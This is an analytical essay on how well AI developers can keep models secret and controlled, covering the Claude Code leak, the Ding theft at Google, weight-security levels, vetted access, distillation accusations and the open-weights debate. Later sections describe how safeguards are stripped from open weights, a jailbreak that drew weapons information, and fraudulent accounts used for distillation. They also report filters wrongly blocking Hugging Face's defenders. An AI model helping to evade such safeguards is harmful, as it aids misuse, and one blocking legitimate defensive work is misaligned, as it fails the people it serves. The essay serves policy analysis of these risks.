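Copyleft has always allowed people to write their own program with the same functions. This used to be so slow and expensive that most companies accepted the licence or paid for a different product. If an AI can do it in five days, a company that dislikes the GPL can get most of the benefit of the code without having to share its changes.

This could matter in cases like the Stockfish dispute, where matching lines of code undermined the claim that Houdini's author had taken only ideas. With a good enough coding tool, a company today might be able to rewrite Stockfish within a week, taking only its ideas. Stockfish's developers would then have little basis for a lawsuit, at least if the rewrite also avoided the original's protected structure.

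Takedown notices also depend on copying. Anthropic could list 97 repositories because they held recognisable copies of its files. For a rewrite, Anthropic would have to explain which protected expression remained, and GitHub's staff are poorly placed to judge that explanation. Another rewrite in a third language would require a new comparison.

Heise's *Claude Code Leak* goes too far in concluding that companies can probably no longer protect intellectual property merely by keeping source code secret. Jin's AI had the original files to work from, while outsiders without them had managed only a partial reconstruction of Claude Code in the preceding year, so secrecy had been protecting something of value. But easy rewriting with AI removes much of the owner's chance to recover from a leak, because deleting the original files no longer helps once someone has a working version in different code.

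AI is also better at rewriting some programs than others. Chardet came with a public test suite, so Claude could keep correcting its code until the tests passed. A company that runs secret software on its own servers gives outsiders neither the code nor the tests. Rewriting Claude Code also would not produce Claude's weights.

### What became of the rewrite

Anthropic does not appear to have had claw-code removed or to have sued over it. Jenkins found it still online at the end of April. He also noted that xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, had given Jin free use of its Grok models, which Jin said "greatly helped" with the rewrite. No reported judgment has settled the legal status of claw-code or of the new chardet.

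By 11 June claw-code had 193,624 stars, compared with 131,730 for Anthropic's own public repository, according to ghtrends. Its developers had moved it to Rust, a faster programming language. But UltraWorkers' *Claw Code*, the project's own page, calls it "closer to a museum exhibit than a product pitch" and refers people who have real work to do to two other tools, which had 889 and 511 stars. Claw-code users still need a model, and those who choose Claude must get a key from Anthropic and pay for what they use.

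The harm to Anthropic is hard to measure. Axios expected the leak to give competitors a free engineering education and a view of Anthropic's plans, but not to ruin the company. The plans lose their value as secrets as Anthropic releases the features, since competitors can then see them. The engineering lessons may stay useful longer, and Anthropic might never learn if a rival used them in a closed product.

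## Keeping closed models from thieves and unapproved users

Anthropic published Claude Code's source by accident, but even a company that guards its secrets carefully can lose them to a thief. It must also decide which customers may use its most dangerous models, and those customers may misuse or share their access. The trial of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, produced an unusually detailed public account of an insider's theft. The main examples of selective access in 2026 were Anthropic and OpenAI, which each reserved their strongest hacking tools for users they had approved.

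### What Ding took

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres, so he had permission to read confidential documents about them. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023.

The files described how Google builds and runs the machines that train large models. They covered the design of its own AI chips, its systems built from other companies' chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. None of the charges concerned a model's weights. Anyone using the methods Ding had taken would still have had to buy or make the chips, build the data centre and train a model.

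Accounts of the theft give different totals because they count different things. The Wire China, which followed the trial, reports that Ding uploaded more than 14,000 pages and that the government considered 2,425 of them to contain trade secrets. Those pages came from 105 documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*.

Ding was looking for a better job in China. In June 2022 a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered to make him its chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800. He left Rongshu the next spring and founded his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to sell software for managing large groups of AI chips. In a November 2023 document, Zhisuan claimed that it had experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and only needed to "replicate and upgrade it". That month Ding told investors in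 Beijing that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build such a system. He still worked for Google, which knew nothing about either company.

### How Google noticed

Google had guards, cameras, badge readers and software that monitored transfers from its network. It restricted the most sensitive documents to employees who needed them for their jobs, and every employee had signed a confidentiality agreement. These measures did little to stop Ding, because he needed the documents for his job.

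On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded another batch of files, and this time Google detected it. When a Google investigator questioned him by video six days later, Ding said he had wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had permanently deleted all the confidential material he had, and the investigator closed the case. Ding had not mentioned the thousand files from the previous year. Google was relying on the word of the person it suspected, a weakness shared by the clause that requires a Llama user to delete the model after breaking the licence.

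Ding then booked a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January and resigned. Google found out only because somebody outside the company told it about his presentation to the investors. It suspended his access on about 29 December, searched its records of his past activity and found the earlier uploads, the first of which was 19 months old. The FBI searched his house on 6 January, the day before his flight. If the tip had come ten days later, he would have been in China, where an American court would have had great difficulty reaching him.

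Google's security staff told the jury that the software tracking uploads and downloads recorded six million events a day. Ding's main series of uploads lasted almost a year, during which the software would have recorded about two billion events. If each of the roughly 1,200 documents he uploaded counted as one event, they made up about one event in 1.7 million. An alarm that went off wrongly for only one event in 100,000 would have produced 60 false alarms a day, each of which somebody would have had to investigate.

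This excuses only part of the failure. Google also had records showing that Ding's laptop was in China on days when somebody was using his badge in California, and its systems were supposed to flag such mismatches. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, told The Wire China that Google's handling of insider threats was "horrific".

The jury nonetheless accepted that these documents were trade secrets, so the company had taken the reasonable steps the law requires to protect them. A company can therefore meet that requirement even if it doesn't detect a theft for a year and a half.

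### Punishment without recovery

Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft in March 2024 and later raised the charges to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage is the more serious offence because the thief must know or intend that the theft will benefit a foreign government. On 29 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco found him guilty on all 14 counts. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called this the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

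In August, less than seven months after the verdict, the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned that part of it and acquitted Ding of espionage. He found that the evidence did not show that Ding had meant to help the Chinese government when he copied the files. By late 2023 Ding was courting state-owned companies and applying to a government talent-recruitment programme, but the charges concerned copying that he had finished that spring. The judge said even the later evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

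The theft convictions stood, and each carried a maximum of ten years. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, which the judge thought too lenient for what he called a systematic and brazen theft. Prosecutors had asked for 70 months, according to the Vietnamese news site Soha in *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*. Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that Ding must also pay a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 to Google. The payment to Google equals about 13 months of the salary Rongshu offered him.

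Ding is appealing against his conviction, and the Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage counts. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that on 19 October the State Department also imposed sanctions on Zhisuan; on MiraclePlus, the start-up programme that had invested in it; and on three firms linked to MiraclePlus. Sanctions can hurt companies that American courts have no power over, but these came almost three years after Google found the theft.

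The files Ding stole may not have spread. The FBI seized his devices and obtained the contents of his accounts, and prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the documents to anyone. They did say that he downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, and nobody can prove that no other copy exists. Still, The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* may be too pessimistic in saying that the material is gone whichever law applies. The outcome was better than Meta's with LLaMA, because the FBI reached Ding before the files were known to have spread.

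The FBI could not recover what Ding had learned. In August 2022 the chairman of Rongshu asked him whether an internal Google library was confidential. Ding answered that the documents were, "but knowledge is not", once a person has left the job. This overstates an employee's legal freedom, because reciting a secret from memory can break a duty of confidence, but it is a fairly accurate description of what a company can enforce. Nobody can search an engineer's memory, and a court could hardly forbid him to use everything he learned about data centres in four years at Google.

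The documents may not have been worth much to anyone else. An expert witness thought it "very implausible" that someone could rebuild Google's system, or even parts of it, from them. He was working for Ding's defence, but other evidence points the same way. Several investors turned Rongshu's project down, one because Ding and his partner had not explained in detail how it would work. A recruiter passed on one company's worry that Google's engineers were used to tools that exist only at Google. Zhisuan had two full-time employees and one part-time. But a large Chinese laboratory with its own chips and hundreds of engineers might have got much more out of the same documents.

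### Security levels for weights

Using stolen weights would take far less work, because the thief would have the finished model. In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues from RAND, an American policy institute, and a security company proposed a scale for how well a developer protects its weights. Their report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, defines five security levels, each meant to withstand a more capable class of attacker. It identifies 38 distinct kinds of attack and estimates which attackers could carry out each one, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a company run by one of the report's co-authors.

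A developer at level 1 can stop amateurs. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 5 is for a developer that a nation-state has made a priority target. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to turn that level into detailed requirements, describes the attackers as years ahead of publicly known techniques and says only that level 5 "could plausibly thwart" them. A level is a prediction about attacks that mostly haven't happened yet, so a developer might learn that it overestimated its level only after its weights are stolen.

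Outside assessors put the leading companies in the middle of the scale. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, rates them broadly equivalent to level 3, and so not equipped to resist nation-states. The companies' own statements have also been modest. Google DeepMind's safety framework has recommended protection at about levels 2 to 4, depending on what a model can do. Anthropic has said that its security standard protects its weights well against most attackers, but that statement doesn't claim they would withstand the best-equipped governments. None of these is a measurement, and the FAR.AI speaker warned, before giving an estimate of current security, that the real level is "not publicly stated anywhere".

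If level 3 is about right, secrecy probably keeps the best closed models from ordinary criminals and careless enthusiasts, but perhaps not from a large intelligence service that badly wants one. That protection is still useful, because a government that stole a model would have good reason to keep it to itself, whereas the person who leaked LLaMA gave it to everyone. But the critics of open AGI also hoped to keep dangerous systems from hostile states, which would require security close to level 5.

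Weights are easier to guard than ideas. They are a small number of very large files, and not everyone who works on a model needs to be able to copy it. The FAR.AI speaker expected developers increasingly to keep weights inside their data centres. At two bytes per parameter, a model the size of Muse Spark Open would take up about 1.6 terabytes. Ding's documents were a tiny fraction of that size, and he needed to read them to do his job. A later RAND report extends the five levels to algorithmic insights, its term for the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. It finds them far harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

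### Mythos, Fable and Astra

A developer with perfectly secure weights still has to decide who may use the model. For years, developers usually let anyone with a credit card use their models, subject to rules and filters. They became much more selective with some of the strongest models of 2026.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only a limited group access to Claude Mythos Preview. In June it published a single safety report for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two products that used the same model with different safeguards. Fable was for general customers, and Mythos, which had fewer restrictions, was for users Anthropic had approved.

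OpenAI similarly restricted access to part of one product. On 1 September it announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the top level for hacking ability on the company's own scale. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers. The version for ordinary customers refused advanced cyber requests.

Vetting users makes sense for hacking capabilities because attackers and defenders need the same skills. A model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software is useful both to the engineer who will repair it and to the criminal who will exploit it, and the two may type almost identical requests. A filter that checks only the request cannot reliably distinguish them, but a developer that has checked who is asking can more safely give the engineer a fuller answer.

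Approving users for a service is much easier to reverse than approving them to download a model, as Meta did for the first LLaMA. The table assumes that the developer keeps records of what users ask.

| What happens | If the user downloaded the weights | If the user has access through the service |
|---|---|---|
| The user turns out to be dishonest | The developer can sue, if it can identify and find the user | The developer can also close the account |
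| The developer discovers a new kind of misuse | It cannot see past use or change the user's copy | It can search old requests for the same pattern and tighten the safeguards for everyone |
| The user lets a stranger in | The stranger can keep a copy for good | The stranger can use the model until somebody notices |
| The user has already obtained a list of software flaws | The user keeps the list | The user keeps the list |

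The last row shows why monitoring has to be quick. Closing an account ends a user's access to the model, but he keeps the answers he already has, just as Ding kept what he knew after his arrest. A developer that reviews its records once a week will be too late to stop a user who needs only one afternoon to get what he wants. Users can also save answers for distillation, which the section on Kimi K3 discusses.

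### A stranger on the first day

*Closing the AI Security Gap* says that a group of unauthorised users reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release, through access that Anthropic had given to an outside contractor. The essay calls this perhaps the most significant in a cluster of security lapses at the company.

The essay describes the group as gaining access to the model, but not as copying its weights. As with the LLaMA leak, one weak link among the approved parties was enough to cause the incident, but the consequences were much less alike. Anthropic still held the model and could shut the group out, while Meta had no way to cut off people who had copies of LLaMA.

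The incident also shows that choosing respectable organisations is only part of vetting. If a developer approves 50 companies and each gives access to 20 employees or contractors, 1,000 people can use the model, and the developer has probably met very few of them. In the earlier example, a secret shared by that many people was more likely than not to leak within a year. To be useful, admission criteria would therefore have to cover who the applicant is, why it wants the model, and how it controls its own accounts and contractors. The phrase "a small group of testers" indicates the approximate size of OpenAI's group but not the standard for joining it.

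Selling one model with two sets of safeguards creates a further risk. Some safeguards are trained into the model, while others are separate programs that check requests and answers. A thief who copied the weights would leave the separate programs behind and could try to train away the rest. The milder version that the public sees therefore doesn't show what would be lost in a theft, and Fable's weights need as much protection from thieves as Mythos's.

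### Who decides whom to trust

The obvious objection to selective access is that a private company decides who gets a powerful tool. Goertzel and Pitt distrusted even saintly self-appointed elites, and an AI company also has investors, rivals and government customers to consider. It could favour a business partner over a competitor and call the choice a safety precaution. It can also change its mind about which uses are acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military applications. Between 2024 and 2026, without a public vote, they gradually reversed these bans and began to seek defence partnerships.

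Somebody has to choose who gets the tool, though, if it is too dangerous for everybody to have. Publishing the weights leaves that choice to anyone who downloads them, including the most hasty people. A government could choose instead and would at least answer to voters, but it may want the hacking tools for its own spies. A company could reduce suspicion about its choices by publishing its criteria, letting rejected applicants appeal and reporting how many competitors it had turned down. These are ordinary practices for anyone who controls access to something scarce, and none would reveal how the model works.

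Restrictions on closed models may also shut out people who need help. In July 2026, they hampered Hugging Face's defence against an attack. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a free program is unlikely to get better treatment than a well-known AI company in an emergency. The attackers, meanwhile, may avoid the restrictions by using stolen access or an open model with its safeguards removed.

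Supporters of restricted release can answer that not all defenders need access to the model to benefit from it. If the maker of a widely used operating system has early access and repairs 50 flaws, everyone who installs the update is safer. This is a good argument for admitting the people who maintain common software first. The argument is weaker for organisations that install updates late or depend on programs they wrote themselves. It also assumes that the head start is long enough to make the repairs, and a rival's model could end it at any time. Hugging Face's experience suggests approving likely defenders before an attack, when there is time to check them.

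### Inspectors inside the company

Outsiders also have trouble checking a developer's claims that a model is too dangerous to release, that its testers are trustworthy and that its weights are safe. The first claim makes the product sound impressive, as the headlines about GPT-2 did, and the other two are hard to test without access to private records. Most security failures never reach court, but the public learned how Google's security had failed in Ding's case because the government prosecuted him and witnesses had to testify before a jury.

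Outsiders already do some checking. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in July 2026, partly because it works with a variety of outside testers. Such testers can check before a model's release whether it is as capable, or as well behaved, as the developer believes. But testing a model reveals little about how the company runs the project, such as who can copy the weights or which employees can use a version without safeguards.

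In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators be embedded in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. An embedded evaluator could compare a company's public claims with its private records over months, instead of examining one finished model for a few weeks. This comes close to the outside check that Krakovna's proposal lacked, and it fits Bostrom's advice on what to be open about.

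Evaluators would add to the number of people who could leak. Adding 20 evaluators to the 50 insiders in the earlier example would lower the chance of keeping the secret for a year from about 95% to 93%. This seems a small added risk, and the company could reduce it by letting evaluators read access records and question staff without giving them the ability to copy the weights.

The evaluators' independence is a bigger difficulty. If the company selects them, pays them and can dismiss them, they have much the same reasons as its employees to avoid a quarrel. Confidentiality agreements might also stop them from telling the public what they find. The arrangement would be more convincing if somebody else appointed them and they could report a serious problem to a regulator without the company's consent. Even then, if they found the chief executive using an unrestricted model against his rivals,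 they would have no power to switch it off, and the company could end their access because the arrangement is voluntary.

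## Kimi K3 and its rivals: how long closed models stay ahead

A company that guards its weights well and chooses its customers carefully can still lose its advantage if someone else builds a similar model and gives it away. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a language model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and published the weights on 27 July. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 performed close to the best closed American models. If open-weight models regularly catch up within months, a closed developer's secrecy can only delay the spread of a dangerous capability by months.

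### A licence aimed at cloud companies

Moonshot AI's licence for K3 begins much like the MIT licence. Anyone with a copy of the model may use, modify and sell it, and the licence explicitly covers the weights as well as the code. The conditions depend on the user's size and business.

| User | What the licence requires |
|---|---|
| Anyone using K3 internally | Keep the copyright and permission notices in copies, and obey the law |
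| A company with a product built on K3 | The same, and display the name "Kimi K3" if the product has over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |
| A company that lets customers send their own requests to models or retrain them, with annual revenue over $20 million | A separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use beyond internal use |

The $20 million in the last row includes all revenue of the company and its affiliates, whether or not it comes from K3. The blog Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. A large cloud company would apparently need Moonshot's agreement even to put K3 in its own chatbot.

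Moonshot's licence terms have become stricter. The licence for K2, released in July 2025, added only the display rule to the MIT terms, as Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. He credits Moonshot for calling K3 "open weight" rather than "open source".

The licence terms make commercial sense. Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after the launch because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights lets other companies run K3 on their own computers, and the licence lets Moonshot bargain with the large ones for a share of what they earn from it. On the day the weights came out, Willison found seven providers offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, mostly at Moonshot's own price.

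The licence does almost nothing to control misuse. Unlike Llama's licences and the RAILs, it doesn't list forbidden uses and only requires users to obey applicable law. An intelligence service that runs K3 on its own machines for its own purposes needs no agreement with Moonshot and doesn't have to display the name.

### Close to the frontier on some tests

K3 did very well on general office work. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on GDPval-AA v2, a test of professional tasks, and second to Claude Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, which tests longer knowledge work. Moonshot priced K3 accordingly, at $3 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that a customer sends and $15 per million that the model writes.

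Moonshot says K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A developer can choose which of its results to advertise, so outside tests are more informative.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, tested K3's hacking ability before its weights were released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 was well behind the closed models. In one test, ExploitBench, a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the most capable open-weight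 model at hacking. But K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the best closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

The other test simulates an attack on a company's network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. However, K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

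An average success rate understates the danger from an attacker who can keep trying. If K3 succeeds 10% of the time, 22 independent attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one success. But K3 succeeded in only one of ten attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders had deliberately left a way through. On a real network, defenders might detect the attacker after the first few failures.

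The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The comparison therefore shows what each model can do, but not how much help it would give someone without approved access. A criminal without that access might get more help from K3 than from a stronger closed model that refuses his requests.

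### Counting the months

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which it would have matched the best model of any kind. The average gap was four months. In an earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI found an average gap of three months.

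Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates the index many times from random samples of the test results. It counts the open model as having caught up if it scores higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is lenient. When Epoch instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag grew from four months to six.

The choice of rule matters for Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.6. It scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months older. K2.6 had not caught up with Gemini 3 Pro under the stricter rule, but it may have under the lenient one, because its true score could plausibly be anywhere from 148 to 159.

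Epoch also measured the average gap in points. In 2026 it was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, which is another reason to think that four months is on the low side.

The rise from three months to four is too small to show that closed developers have become better at protecting their lead. Epoch revises the index as results come in, and between the earlier table and the later one the original K2's score rose from 134.8 to 140.6, while GPT-5's stayed at 150. Epoch says its method may understate the gap for two reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving scores on the public ones. Closed developers also keep some of their best models unreleased, and a model without enough public results gets no score.

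AISI measured the gap in hacking differently. It gave models 70 separate tasks, some that a data analyst might solve and others that need more than ten years' experience, and looked for older closed models that did about as well as the open ones. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In the simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released during most of 2025.

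That range understates how far V4-Pro lags. In the network attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best at hacking even when new. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, and it warns against applying any of its figures to other abilities. But its staff made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so a determined attacker might get slightly better results from them.

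Other measures give similar results. On a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, open-weight models were about seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Using another combined index, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that GLM-5.2 had matched a version of GPT that was 3.4 months older. But matching an older model did not put GLM-5.2 at the frontier, according to the same page, since it scored 51 when Claude Fable 5 already had 60.

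The lag may be partly due to the leading closed developers having more computers and money, not just to secrecy. But if they published their weights on the day of release, the public would have no wait, so withholding them does delay public access by roughly four to seven months. AISI regards this as time for defenders to prepare, with help from the strongest closed models. A software company can repair many flaws in four months, but a hospital that replaces its equipment every ten years may not benefit much. Bostrom's hypothetical control method, which took six months to install and test, might not be ready in time either.

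The average lag is a poor guide to how soon open-weight models will match a sudden jump in ability. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest increases in hacking ability it had ever recorded, from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. At the usual lag, an open-weight model would match them between August and November. AISI cautions that its results do not predict this, and K3 was still well short of the frontier in July.

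### Twenty-four thousand accounts

Open-weight developers may catch up partly through distillation, which means training their models on the closed models' answers. A weaker model can learn some of a stronger one's skills this way without access to its weights. Companies commonly do this with their own models, as Meta did when it made Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark.

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It claimed that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with the model. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

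AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* cites Anthropic's figures of over 13 million exchanges with Claude for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. Moonshot's exchanges supposedly focused on programming, using software tools and reasoning through long tasks.

Anthropic said it had linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, details recorded with the requests and signs of shared infrastructure (Miller, 2026, *Anthropic Identifies Illicit Campaigns Targeting Its AI Models*). Other AI companies helped to confirm the findings. Such evidence could identify who sent the requests, but it is less direct evidence of what they did with the answers, because the training took place on computers that Anthropic could not see. Anthropic also competes with the three companies, and outsiders cannot check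 its private records. Just Security goes further than this evidence allows when it says it is "now clear" that engineering alone does not explain China's efficiency gains.

None of the three had replied publicly or answered journalists' questions when TechInformed published its account. Their silence proves little, since a company may have legal reasons not to discuss an accusation, whether or not it is true.

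Press reports made the accusation sound more like a crime than Anthropic's own words did. The Hacker News (2026) wrote that the companies had acted "illegally", and Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic alleged a violation of corporate law. Anthropic had written "illicitly" and mentioned breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions. It does not allow the use of Claude in China, so a laboratory there could not honestly become a customer.

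Anthropic can close an account for breaking its terms of service, quickly and without going to court. But the accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, so losing one would hardly matter to a company with thousands, and Anthropic would not get the answers back. To get compensation, Anthropic would have to prove who was behind the accounts and then enforce a judgment, probably in China. American law might not help much either. Henderson and Lemley expected clauses against building competing models to be the weakest of all, and the doubts about human authorship apply to Claude's text as much as to its weights. A trade-secret claim might be stronger if a court decided that using false accounts was an improper way to obtain information, but Anthropic had willingly shown the same kinds of answers to millions of customers.

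### What Moonshot may have worked out for itself

Moonshot launched K3 five months after the February statement, so the statement cannot show how the company made it. But after the launch, American officials and Anthropic accused Moonshot of distilling models such as Claude Fable 5 to train K3, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* reports that White House officials also accused the company of using restricted Nvidia chips, and that Moonshot had not publicly responded.

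Anthropic published Fable 5 in June, so Moonshot had at most six or seven weeks to use Fable 5's answers before launching K3. That might be enough time to polish a nearly finished model, but probably not to design and train one with 2.8 trillion parameters.

Moonshot attributes K3's abilities to its research, and has published a good deal of it. A 47-page report describes K3's training methods, the obstacles its engineers met and the machines needed to run the model. Moonshot also released software for running the model efficiently and for passing data between chips. It claims that K3's design gets 2.5 times as much intelligence from a unit of computing as K2's did. That number is hard to check because there is no agreed unit of intelligence, but outsiders can test the published software. Moonshot could not have got an efficient design or a working cluster of chips from another model's answers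 alone.

The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that K3's weakness in hacking and mathematics could be a sign of distillation. It could also mean that Moonshot had less computing power or cared more about programming and office work. The company's earlier progress doesn't settle the question, because good research, copying or both could explain its models' 11-point rise on Epoch's index between July 2025 and April 2026.

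Outsiders would need K3's full training data to tell how much the model owes to distillation and how much to Moonshot's own engineers, and Moonshot has not released it. The answer matters for control because closed developers can make distillation harder by checking new customers more carefully, sharing information about suspicious accounts and limiting what their models reveal. If Moonshot mostly relied on its own engineers, these measures would extend the closed models' lead very little.

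### Copies nobody can recall

If Moonshot discovered that K3 was more dangerous than it had thought, it could remove the files from its own page but not from other people's disks. One Hugging Face user already hosts a copy of the weights under a separate account, with the description from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. AISI says that once developers publish weights, they permanently lose the ability to monitor users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model.

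K3's size keeps it off ordinary computers. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so holding them would take at least 20 of the 80-gigabyte chips on which people ran the largest LLaMA model in 2023. Renting 20 at the price Presser quoted then would cost about $40 an hour. This would put off a bored teenager, but not a criminal gang with some money and technical skill. A company that hosts K3 could monitor its customers and turn some away, but a criminal can avoid such companies by renting the chips himself.

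Users can also remove the safeguards inside the weights, a process called "abliteration", from "ablation" and "obliteration". CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", and Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS that the safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless". That may be a little strong for a casual user who downloads the original version, but the same user could easily find a modified one by searching.

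A user can also jailbreak a model, which means tricking it with words without changing its weights. In a week-long exercise, the security company Mindgard jailbroke Kimi K2.6 and reported that the model then offered information about weapons and terrorist attacks. Mindgard sells protection for AI systems, and its account does not establish that the instructions would have worked. Closed models can be jailbroken too, but Anthropic, for example, could find and ban customers who had used Claude in ways that might support biological weapons, because their requests went through its service. Moonshot could not do the same for a private copy of K2.6.

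### When the closed models refused

Honest users also benefit because nobody can take an open-weight model back. They can build on it without worrying that the developer will change it, raise the price or close their accounts. AISI lists other benefits. A hospital can keep its patients' data on its own machines, an engineer can adapt the model to an unusual task, and safety researchers can examine the weights directly, as some of AISI's own staff do.

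Hugging Face's response to the July 2026 attack is the best example of open weights helping in an emergency. When its staff tried to analyze what the attackers had left behind, the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, CBS News reports. The staff used open-weight models instead.

This shows that filters can fail the people they are meant to protect, but it doesn't show that defenders generally need open weights, since closed developers could approve some defenders in advance. The open models were good enough for this investigation even though they trailed the frontier. A defender with a six-month-old open model might not do so well against an attacker with a much stronger closed one.

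### The dispute over restrictions

American companies argued publicly over open weights the week Moonshot released the weights for K3. An open letter of 24 July urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Digital Trends reported that the number of companies supporting the letter had doubled from 25 to 50 within a day, and CBS News later reported more than 70. Both reports are probably about the same letter.

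The signatories included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. They accepted that open-weight models carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that more people can find and repair flaws when the weights are public. They also said that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', a timely point after the attack on Hugging Face. Many had commercial reasons as well. Nvidia sells chips to anybody who wants to run a model, and a company that builds products on free weights does not have to pay Anthropic for access.

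Anthropic and Amazon had not signed when Digital Trends reported on the letter. Days later Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejected the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, writing that the opposite was "at least as likely". Researchers can study a model's weaknesses more thoroughly when they have the weights, but so can attackers, and only the developer of a closed model can send a fix to every user. Amodei's company would also lose customers if free models became good enough to replace Claude.

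Even people at the same company disagreed. OpenAI signed the letter, but Dean W. Ball, its head of strategic futures, had recently written that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism".

Governments have treated K3 largely as a dispute between China and the United States. When some American officials reportedly called for investigations and threatened sanctions against Chinese AI companies, China's Ministry of Commerce said such moves had no factual or legal basis, according to *China's Moonshot AI open-sources key infrastructure technologies behind Kimi K3* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

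On 4 November, Jennifer Tridgell, Chinmayi Sharma and John Speed Meyers asked in *Where the Weight Lies* (2026) what an American ban on open weights would look like and whether anybody could implement it. Such a ban was still hypothetical then, and none appears to have taken effect by December 2026.

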